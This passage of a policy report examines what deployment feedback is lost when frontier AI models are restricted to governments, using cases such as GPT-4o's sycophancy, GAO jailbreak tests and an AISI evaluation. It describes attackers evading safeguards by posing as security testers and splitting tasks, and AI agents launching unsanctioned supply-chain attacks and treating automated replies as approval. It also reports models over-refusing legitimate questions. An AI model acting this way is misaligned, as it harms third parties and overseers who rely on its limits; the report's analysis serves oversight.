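Governments outside the United States also get access to some models before the public. European authorities had the less restricted Large 4 before its weights were public, and Britain's institute tested Mythos Preview, which the public never got. Since 2023, China has required some public chatbots to undergo security assessments before launch, although a civilian regulator runs them. In all three cases the access was for testing, and none shows that soldiers or intelligence analysts used a model in their work before the public could.

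Other countries have also pursued exclusive military versions of AI models. ChatBIT was a military adaptation of a public model, and France has agreed to have Mistral's models fine-tuned on its defense data. These versions are exclusive because of their extra training, and nothing published suggests that their underlying abilities exceed those of the best public models.

The NSA's reported use of Mythos is different because it gave an intelligence agency a more capable model than the public could use. No public evidence shows that another country's military or intelligence service has had similar access. This absence is modest evidence that Britain and France have no such arrangement, since their suppliers announce so much of what they sell. It is much weaker evidence for China, where a developer could supply the PLA secretly.

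The United States also has unusual power over other governments' access, because American companies make most of the leading closed models. In June, a single order from the US government cut off its allies' access to two of the world's strongest models. The French government can influence Mistral's future releases, but it cannot recall Large 4 now that the weights are public. Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice president, said that after such a release "it's impossible to contain access".

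## What feedback is lost when the public cannot use a model?

Developers discover many of a model's faults only after people start using it. Deployment feedback is what they and others learn from this use. It comes from the company's logs, from users who complain or try to make the model misbehave, and from outsiders such as researchers, journalists and rival companies.

An agency that uses the same model as the public benefits from all of this feedback without doing anything. It loses the most feedback with a model such as Claude Gov, which the public has never had, or Mythos Preview, which went only to vetted organisations. The loss also depends on how the model is deployed. In a limited commercial release, the developer has fewer users but can usually still monitor them. In a government cloud, the contract determines what the developer sees. On an air-gapped network, the developer sees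 only what the customer sends.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and accidentally made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's standard tests and an A/B test had both looked good before the launch. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test that measured it. OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

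The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the update had a fault every earlier check had missed. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The kind of feedback mattered as well as the number of users. The A/B test also involved real users, but it mostly recorded ratings and usage, and people who have just been flattered tend to give a thumbs-up. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal based on those ratings helped cause the fault. Written complaints and published examples were more informative. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for encouragement and got a reply celebrating hunger. A government portal that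 collected only ratings could miss the same problem even with a million users.

Developers can also see from logs that people are using a model for something unexpected. OpenAI learned that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been much less common a year earlier, and decided to make it part of its safety work. GenAI.mil has more than 1.7 million users, who may also be finding uses the Pentagon did not expect, but ChatGPT Mil keeps their data inside the department's environment.

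Agencies that used GPT-4o through Azure Government probably never received the sycophantic version. In February 2025, that service still offered the original May 2024 model. The delay meant that the public found the fault first, although officials treat such delays as a defect. An agency that gets a model before the public does loses the benefit of having the public find its faults first.

Government users' complaints can still reach a developer, as they did when Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, but the CDC was using the commercial model. The order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also quotes Anthropic's statement that it "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage limits. Claude may have worked well, but every model makes mistakes, and a company would hear the same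 praise if complaints stopped at Palantir or an agency's help desk. Anthropic was also suing the government at the time, so it had good reason to mention satisfied customers.

### Grok's failures in July 2025

Some failures are easy to notice because they happen in public. In July 2025, xAI's Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers, many of them as replies on the social network X, where anyone could read them. Someone had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims, according to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. xAI later removed the instruction.

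The Pentagon awarded xAI its contract about a week after the incident. The fault had been quickly noticed, widely reported and traced to a likely cause, which is about as well as public feedback can work, but it did not stop the purchase. The award may have been in preparation for months, and a buyer could reasonably have decided that a bad instruction was easy to fix, but feedback only helps if buyers take it into account.

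The General Services Administration was more cautious. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that his staff wanted to test Grok without a system prompt, then with one, and then with a "negative" one. This is a sensible way to separate faults in the model from faults in its instructions.

A government edition has its own system prompt, so it would not necessarily have inherited Grok's fault. For the same reason, the public cannot discover a fault in the government's prompt. If a bad instruction biased an assistant on GenAI.mil, each user would see only their own conversation and might dismiss a biased answer as a one-off mistake.

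### Adversarial users and covert tests

Many people try to get round a public model's safeguards, whether out of curiosity, for money or to cause harm. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by trying to get round them without telling the companies.

MeriTalk (2026) reports that the GAO randomly assigned two of the assistants to a scenario about an attack with mass casualties, and the other two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted at first, but the investigators got past their safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The GAO published its report on 18 November 2026 but withheld the prompts and methods.

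The companies had records of these conversations, but their monitoring did little to stop them. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the test ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). So a company can have the logs and still learn about a problem from somebody else.

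Averages can also hide this kind of problem, because a malicious user can ignore hundreds of refusals if a few answers are enough. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. It said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had led to those three, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The GAO still concluded that ChatGPT had supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

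The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the assistants. Anthropic also objected that the GAO had not compared the assistants with an ordinary internet search, so the tests don't show how much AI added. Some details in the plans were also wrong. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions misplaced roads on a map and high walls that would have blocked the view of a target.

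The GAO could run these tests secretly because anyone can get an account. To test Claude Gov, it would need clearances and the cooperation of the agency using the model, which would then know about the test in advance. Ordinary users of a restricted model also have less reason to probe it. A security company that did so could lose access its business depends on, and an analyst who tried to trick a classified system might have to explain it to a security officer. Official testers can do some of this work, but they are a much smaller and less varied group than the public.

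### Researchers, journalists and rivals

Independent researchers can ask questions that neither the developer nor its customers thought to ask. For example, FitzGerald and colleagues were able to measure how often 31 models refused military questions, because outsiders had access to all of them. Nobody outside the government and its suppliers can run the same test on Claude Gov.

Invited researchers can also find many flaws, but the host decides whether to publish them. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days testing several AI systems in an exercise that NIST ran with the group Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study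 under wraps*, NIST never published the study, reportedly to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Any researcher could still look for the same weakness in Llama because its weights are public. If Llama had been a closed government model, the unpublished study might have been the only record of the weakness.

Journalists often test whether a product does what its maker claims. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers planning violent attacks and ran hundreds of tests on ten chatbots. Eight gave actionable help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). For classified models, journalists depend on leaks and freedom-of-information lawsuits. The Intercept got hundreds of pages of contracts this way, but journalists can't learn from them how often a model gives a wrong answer.

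Rival developers know where models usually fail and have a commercial reason to look for each other's weaknesses. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated requests for dangerous help, while OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in a test for false statements, which made it less useful. Both companies stressed that the tests were artificial, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The finding about GPT-4o still mattered to federal agencies because they had the model in their own clouds.

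A restricted release can include the developer's rivals. Google was one of the launch partners for Mythos Preview, although it presumably joined to protect its own software. On classified networks, the Pentagon can compare several companies' models, but the companies may never see the results.

### Misuse investigations

Some misuse is visible only to someone who can compare many conversations. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had uncovered an espionage campaign after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September. It was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

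The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defenses. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, so a filter that judged requests separately could easily miss the attack. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, and during that time it closed accounts and warned the affected organizations. A victim might have noticed the intrusion but would have had little chance of learning that Claude had carried out most of it.

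Anthropic also learned that Claude was limited as an attacker because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic released few technical details, so outsiders could not check its account of who was responsible. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had reported other misuse, including an extortion scheme in which Claude helped decide what data to steal and how much money to demand, and North Koreans' use of Claude to get remote jobs at American companies.

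On a classified network, anyone who misuses the model is likely to be an insider, such as an employee who looks up a former partner or a spy who asks for summaries of files. An insider could also split a suspicious task into parts that look innocent. Anthropic cannot read Claude Gov's risk scores, so any investigation is up to the customer. The Pentagon has long experience of catching insiders and may do this well. But Anthropic would not necessarily learn how Claude had helped an insider who was caught, and without knowing that, it could not use the case to improve its safeguards.

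### What survives restricted access

The table is a judgment of how well each feedback channel would usually work. A contract can make a channel work better than the table shows. For example, OpenAI says it runs its own filters on the Pentagon's classified cloud.

| Channel | What it has revealed | Limited commercial release | Government cloud | Air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Heavy use of ChatGPT for personal advice | Survives, with fewer users | Depends on the contract | Only the customer has them |
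| User complaints | GPT-4o's sycophancy | Survives, from a narrower group | Survives if the agency or host passes them on | Weak, and secrecy may remove the details |
| Adversarial users | Ways round the safeguards of four major assistants | Reduced, since users risk losing access | Mostly lost | Lost, except for official testers and malicious insiders |
| Independent researchers | Frequent refusals of military questions | Needs the developer's approval | Only through the public version of the model | Only through the public version of the model |
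| Journalists | Help for simulated teenagers planning violence | Interviews with users, few direct tests | Leaks and public records | Leaks and redacted records |
| Misuse investigations | An espionage campaign | Survives, and the developer knows who the users are | Depends on who holds the logs | Only the customer can investigate |
| Rival evaluators | Weak refusals in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Survives if a rival is among the users | Needs permission | Very unlikely |

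A limited commercial release preserves more feedback than its small number of users suggests, because the developer keeps its logs and can ask skilled customers what went wrong. An air-gapped model with no public version loses the most feedback, because outsiders can't test it and the developer can't monitor it.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails seriously once in every 10 million prompts. If government staff send it 30 million prompts, or about 18 for each user of GenAI.mil, they would see an average of 3 serious failures. A public assistant with the same failure rate and 1.2 billion weekly users, each sending 10 prompts a week, would receive 12 billion prompts and fail seriously about 1,200 times a week.

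Most users don't report a bad answer. If users report 1% of failures, the developer can expect 0.03 reports from the government and 12 a week from the public. If the failures are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one government user encounters the fault, but only a 3% chance that anyone reports it. The government would have to send 3 billion prompts, 100 times as many, to raise the chance of a report to 95%, and the public sends that many in less than two days.

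The advantage of public use is much smaller for common faults, as the table shows.

| Failure rate | Government failures | Government reports | Public failures per week | Public reports per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 1,200,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 30 | 0.3 | 12,000 | 120 |
| 1 in 10 million | 3 | 0.03 | 1,200 | 12 |

The government hardly needs the public's help to find a fault that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, because thirty reports are enough to find most faults. Public use helps with rarer faults, which can still matter. In February, a person familiar with the Pentagon's talks with developers asked Axios whether even a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour might be too dangerous to accept.

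The reporting rate is much easier to change than the number of users. If trained government staff reported half the failures they encountered, the rarest fault in the table would produce 1.5 reports on average, and the chance of at least one would rise from 3% to 78%. An agency could move toward that rate by adding a prominent button for reporting problems and having a person read the reports.

### What the example leaves out

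The example assumes that everyone asks the same kinds of question. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the uses of classified networks, and few members of the public do either. Suppose that 1% of the 30 million government prompts contain a type of military report that no civilian ever sees, and that the model misreads one in a thousand of these reports. Government users would encounter 300 failures that public use would never reveal, no matter how many prompts the public sent.

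Public models also refuse many military questions. If the developer trains a government version to answer them, the public cannot see those answers or report errors in them. Public feedback is therefore least informative about the behaviour the developer changed.

A user also has to recognise a failure before reporting it. Someone who asks for a recipe or code can usually tell if the answer is bad, but an intelligence analyst who asks what a foreign commander intends may not find out for years, if ever, whether the answer was right. The 1% in the example could be far too high for this kind of work.

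A report is useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o before the launch, but the company overruled them. Twelve genuine reports a week could easily be missed among thousands of complaints about slow answers or forgotten passwords. A smaller number of careful reports from people the developer knows might get more attention.

### The strike on Minab

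On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using Maven, which runs Claude and other AI tools, to help generate "points of interest" and speed up its operations. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April.

Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that Amodei said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he told Bloomberg. He added that a human makes the final decision and that he thought the military had followed this principle.

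The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) rightly points out that these statements are hard to reconcile, since someone who doesn't know how the military used a model can't know whether it followed the principle. Amodei may have been relying on the military's general rules, which would support a belief about what normally happens but not about this strike.

The mistake may have had nothing to do with AI. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* relays a New York Times report that, according to preliminary Pentagon investigations, the United States was at fault and outdated targeting data may have been the cause. The school was on the same block as buildings that the Revolutionary Guard's navy used.

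Without the records, Anthropic cannot tell whether Claude was involved or what needs fixing. If nobody used Claude for this target, the company has nothing to fix. If Claude repeated an old record without mentioning its age, Anthropic or Palantir could make the system check dates and warn the user. If Claude had current information and misread it, the fault would be in the model and might affect other customers.

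In April, Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This matches the undisputed facts in the California case, which are better evidence than the conflicting accounts anonymous sources gave in February. One person familiar with the Pentagon talks told Axios that they doubted the company could see enough to be comfortable with every use of Claude. Another said Anthropic did have visibility and was confident that the military was following its policies. The second source may have been referring to what the company heard from Palantir or from officials.

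Outsiders know even less, which can distort the public record. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents drawn from news reports. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) records the strike, although its summary describes Claude's exact role as uncertain. A researcher counting military AI failures could include this strike without knowing whether an AI system was at fault.

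The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) criticizes the lack of any requirement for the military or the companies to disclose what Claude did in the campaign against Iran. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Guariglia (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that government secrecy prevents the public and lawmakers from learning of a model's mistakes. He warned that trade secrets could also keep evidence from people who sue over the government's use of AI. Some of this secrecy protects soldiers and sources, but an agency could publish how many serious errors it found in a year without naming targets.

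### Feedback that only military use supplies

Classified use can also teach developers things that public use cannot. An official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government computer systems during tests Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Members of the public could not legally have run these tests. The agencies can repair the flaws, and Anthropic learns how its model performs against well-protected networks.

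Only classified use would fully show how often a model leaks secrets between offices with different permissions. A specialist quoted in *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026) gave the example of a spy's name. Businesses have a milder version of this problem with personnel files and salaries, so commercial use might give some warning of such leaks.

Military use may also reveal how AI changes the people who rely on it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the project that produced Maven, told a workshop at Stanford that ambitious officers might use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked. Answering that would require more than testing Claude alone. It would mean comparing targeting decisions made with and without Claude, including how long people spent on each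 and how many turned out to be wrong, and only the military has those records.

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts provide for developers to get some of this feedback through briefings and test datasets. But officials choose what to share, and they have much more reason to request a feature than to describe an operation that went badly. A developer could therefore learn a lot about what the military wants from its model but little about the harm the model does.

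### The cost of learning in public

Wide release also causes many of the harms that it reveals. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The user who asked for praise of their hunger was pretending to be ill, but people who really had the illness may have made similar requests. Anthropic learned from the Chinese espionage campaign only after the attackers had got into several organisations. The attackers would have found Claude Code much harder to use if it had been available only to vetted companies.

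This is a strong argument against testing models on the public, particularly for hacking or weapons, where a single successful misuse can do lasting damage. It is weaker for faults such as flattery, which do modest harm to most people and can be corrected within days. It also matters whether the developer can withdraw a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

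A faulty model still causes harm when it is kept from the public. Fewer people are exposed to it, but they may be making more serious decisions and have fewer ways to report problems. A sycophantic assistant that told a commander his plan was excellent could do more damage in one conversation than in thousands of chats about holidays.

Developers can reduce the harm by widening access gradually. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an extra "alpha" stage in which volunteers would try some models and give direct feedback before launch. It also promised to give more weight to testers' doubts. Volunteers know they are testing something unfinished, so this is fairer than experimenting on everyone. But they tend to be enthusiasts and may not use a model as a lonely or desperate person would.

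Anthropic's paired release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is another compromise. Because the two are essentially the same model, public complaints about Fable 5's false statements or flattery can help improve both. But those complaints reveal much less about how Mythos 5 handles the security work that Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic depends on what its vetted users are willing and legally able to tell it about that work.

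## Can official testing and embedded staff replace that feedback?

Official testing and embedded staff can replace that feedback only in part. Official testers can look for dangers they already know about, sometimes with better access than any member of the public, but they are much less likely to find faults that nobody thought to look for. In the United States, the two main testing offices have also largely stopped publishing their findings.

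### Cleared staff and company-run safeguards

OpenAI's agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks gives the company several ways to learn how its models behave there. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates and updates the filters around them. Company engineers with security clearances help the government use the models. Cleared safety and alignment researchers are also "in the loop", a phrase OpenAI does not define.

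Cloud hosting makes the monitoring possible because, on a classified cloud, cleared staff could see which requests the filters blocked and adjust the filters. OpenAI claims that this lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the contract's limits on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions. A model installed on a drone might have no connection through which anyone could check its filters or correct a fault.

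Filters work best against misuse that their designers expected, and even then they may lack the context to detect it. A request to summarise somebody's phone records can look the same whether that person is a foreign officer or an American. Ordinary mistakes are harder to catch. If the model confuses two villages in an intelligence summary, a filter built to flag surveillance or weapons would not catch the error.

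The engineers might hear about such a mistake because they work near the people who would notice it. They could recover some of the user feedback that a developer loses on a classified network. An engineer who can ask a planner what went wrong will also learn more than a thumbs-down would show. But their job is to make the product work for the customer, so they may fix a problem on the spot without asking whether it affects other users.

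OpenAI has not disclosed whether the safety researchers read conversations or only see statistics, and this affects how much they can learn. Ten researchers who each read 200 prompts a day, with the answers, would get through 500,000 in a year of 250 working days. If government staff sent 30 million prompts that year and the model failed seriously once in every 10 million, there would be three failures on average, and the researchers would have about a 5% chance of reading one of them. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, they would read about 50 examples. A small team can therefore find common faults by reading, but it needs a filter or a complaint to find rare ones.

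The researchers also can't freely share what they learn. Under the ordinary rules for classified information, they can discuss it only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know. A researcher who saw the model misread a secret document could tell the responsible officials and some cleared colleagues, but not an uncleared colleague who trains OpenAI's next model. A description of the fault without the secrets, such as "the model confuses similar place names in long documents", might be enough to fix it. The public would learn of the fault only if the government allowed the company to publish it and the company wanted to.

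In March 2026 the Pentagon also planned a working group of AI developers, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff. The group could warn one developer about a fault found in another's model. OpenAI expected it to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security, but did not mention sharing failure reports.

These terms are a real improvement on Anthropic's position because they give OpenAI at least some chance of investigating misuse. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts at all. The terms help independent researchers and journalists much less, since they still have to take OpenAI's word for what it sees.

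### Military test and evaluation

OpenAI's contract cites a Pentagon directive that requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the military uses AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. That directive is about weapons, so it does not clearly cover a model that summarises intelligence or drafts a plan.

The military has long experience with operational tests, which would suit such a model. In these tests, ordinary troops use a new system under realistic conditions while testers measure whether it helps them do their job. Testers could give planners a simulated campaign, let half of them use the model and compare the two groups' errors. They could also test the model on military documents that civilians never see and check its answers against known facts, which would reveal faults that public use could not.

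The Pentagon has said little about whether it does this with frontier models. After it signed the four contracts of July 2025, a reporter asked how it had vetted the models, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. A defense official replied that the department would assess the models' "opportunities and risks" in its own use cases and was following "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate.

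Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called this answer a missed opportunity. He thought the department should have said plainly that it would work with the companies on testing. When he ran the centre, he kept sensitive details from reporters but felt he owed the public an account of how it tested its systems. He did not object to staff experimenting with the models, but for operational use he wanted the companies to share their internal test results and the government to be able to run its own tests.

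Shanahan also asked whether the companies had given the Pentagon their models' weights. Testers with the weights could, for example, study a model's internal activity or retrain a copy to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company does not share its weights. It has good commercial and security reasons for this, but government testers may have to rely mostly on Claude's outputs as a result.

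Heidy Khlaaf was more critical. She pointed out that proper testing usually takes far longer than the Pentagon had taken to award the contracts, and doubted that the models would meet the usual standards for critical military systems. The Pentagon could fairly reply that it was buying prototypes and couldn't test agents that nobody had built yet. Khlaaf accepts that some experimental projects don't need such testing, but argues that experiments with national-security data carry their own risks. Seven months after the contracts, US Central Command was using Claude in a war, and no test of the model for that work has become public.

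By then, the office best placed to demand such a test had lost much of its staff. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks whether new weapons and other systems work before troops depend on them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He called some of its functions redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

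Later reports describe larger cuts. The GAO found that Hegseth had reduced the office's authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, a 76% cut, and that the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) put the cuts at about 74% of staff and nearly 80% of the budget. The percentages probably differ because some are based on people in post and others on authorised positions, including vacant ones.

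The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 but only 173 in 2025, according to the GAO findings in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their testing. But the office's staff also warned that the armed services could use rapid prototyping to avoid tests the law requires. The frontier AI contracts are for prototypes, although it is unclear whether any of them has ever been on the office's list.

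Hegseth defended his wider purchasing reforms by saying the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is a serious argument, since troops can also die while waiting for equipment, and a supplier can correct software after troops start using it. But the supplier can correct only the faults it hears about, so an agency that tests less beforehand needs better reports from users afterwards, and those reports are hard to pass on from classified networks.

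In 2026 the test office also removed its annual reports from public view. Reading them now requires a Defense Department identity card, even though the law requires the office to publish them online. An official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. That danger may be real, but the office could have withheld only the sensitive passages. It removed whole reports, including old ones that anyone could already have copied.

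### CAISI

CAISI is better suited to testing frontier AI than a weapons-testing office is, because it has classified access and uses models with reduced safeguards. It can therefore examine some things that ordinary users cannot, such as whether a model can help with a task that depends on secret knowledge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work.

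The table compares it with its British counterpart, AISI.

| | CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Publication of model tests | Halted in June 2026, with at least one exception | Frequent |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
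| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The British funding figure is an estimate based on two comparisons. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's budget, and Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's $15 million.

CAISI may have made findings that the developers' reports don't credit to it, perhaps because it shared them with the companies privately or because they were too sensitive to publish. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, so even good work by CAISI does little to replace independent research.

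CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Since then, the director of CAISI's parent institute has run the centre alongside his own job.

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November described the reporting line as informal.

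The move may give testers more influence, and perhaps more money, by placing them nearer to the president's advisers. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's new models days before the government forced them offline in June, but Transformer reports that its findings had little influence on that decision. The danger is that testers will soften findings that embarrass the administration or a favoured company. Published reports would be the best protection against this, because outsiders could compare them with the decisions that followed.

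In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In July, the centre and AISI still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone could download and test. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor and AISI had jointly published pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The public loses the most when CAISI does not publish assessments of models that outsiders cannot get and test themselves.

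### The UK institute's published tests

AISI shows that an official tester can publish results on restricted models. It released an evaluation of Mythos Preview while the public had no access to it, which gave outsiders evidence besides Anthropic's own claims. It also studies faults that have little to do with hacking, such as flattery, and has been testing the monitors that leading developers use internally.

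AISI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra shows what testers can learn with special access. The public version has filters to block hacking, but AISI tested the model with those filters off. AISI could also read the model's full reasoning, which users normally can't.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Astra would attack people outside the limits of its task. A model wrote 100 scenarios in which Astra had to solve a difficult security challenge and was told which computers it was allowed to attack. Astra typically began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and appeared to have internet access that somebody had left on by accident. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the result of each command, so Astra never touched a real network. The researchers ran each scenario five times.

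A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target uses. Astra sometimes invented an identity, contacted the simulated volunteer maintainer of an open-source project and offered a change with malicious code hidden in it. It tried to deliver the code in 29.2% of its runs, including attempts that the maintainer rejected, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs. GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced a smaller set of scenarios.

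Astra often requested permission before acting and always received the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early tests, Astra treated this reply as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it.

The researchers then added one sentence to those ten scenarios, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs with an attempted attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. A military user needs this sort of feedback because it identifies a fault and a simple way to reduce it, and shows that the simple way isn't enough on its own.

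The 29.2% comes from scenarios that the researchers designed to tempt Astra, so it doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this in normal use. The missing filters would probably also have stopped much of what it did. Astra may have behaved worse because it suspected a simulation. It spotted some errors in the simulated environment but also invented some, once claiming that a 64-character code had only 63. Souly and colleagues still considered the behaviour concerning because Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

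The main weakness of official testing is that testers look for problems they already know about. AISI designed this test after AI agents had attacked real targets during other evaluations, including one of its own. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, when agents took what it called unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of them, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack. These incidents told the researchers what to look for in Astra, but they acknowledge that they looked for one specific kind of misbehaviour and very probably missed others.

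OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-4o in 2025, when it had no test for flattery until users complained. Testers can measure a known fault far more precisely than the public can, but somebody has to find it first. If a model's only users are analysts on a classified network, fewer people will find new faults, and those who do may not be allowed to tell the testers.

AISI also relies on developers for access, which it has kept so far even after publishing unwelcome results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that by December AISI had tested both Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled. But there is no public sign that AISI has tested Claude Gov or any other American classified model. As a foreign body, it would need the US government's permission to do so, and it probably couldn't publish what it found.

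### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip shows how a secret review can be right and still miss a serious flaw. The US government proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret.

To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine the cipher. In July 1993 they reported that they saw no significant risk of anyone breaking it by a shortcut, but they left the rest of the system for a later report.

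In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the protocol around the cipher that let a user keep the strong encryption while defeating the feature meant to let the government listen. Blaze didn't know how the secret cipher worked, but he had a prototype device to experiment with.

The experts' assessment of the cipher held up. After the NSA published the design in 1998, outside cryptographers found no practical way to break the full cipher. Blaze succeeded because he asked a different question about the same product.

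A cleared team could make the same kind of mistake with an AI model. It might correctly find that the model refuses to reveal secrets but overlook a fault in the software that decides which files the model can open. The risk is probably greater for a language model than for a cipher, because a language model has many more uses. Blaze's work also shows that outsiders don't need to see everything. A public version of a model can serve as their prototype, even if its weights and the government's instructions stay secret. If the developer never releases a version, outsiders have nothing comparable to test.

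The comparison is limited because the flaw Blaze published mainly embarrassed the government. Publishing a weakness in a model with advanced hacking skills could help criminals, so outside testers may sometimes have to wait to publish until the developer has fixed it.

### Should companies forecast their own risks?

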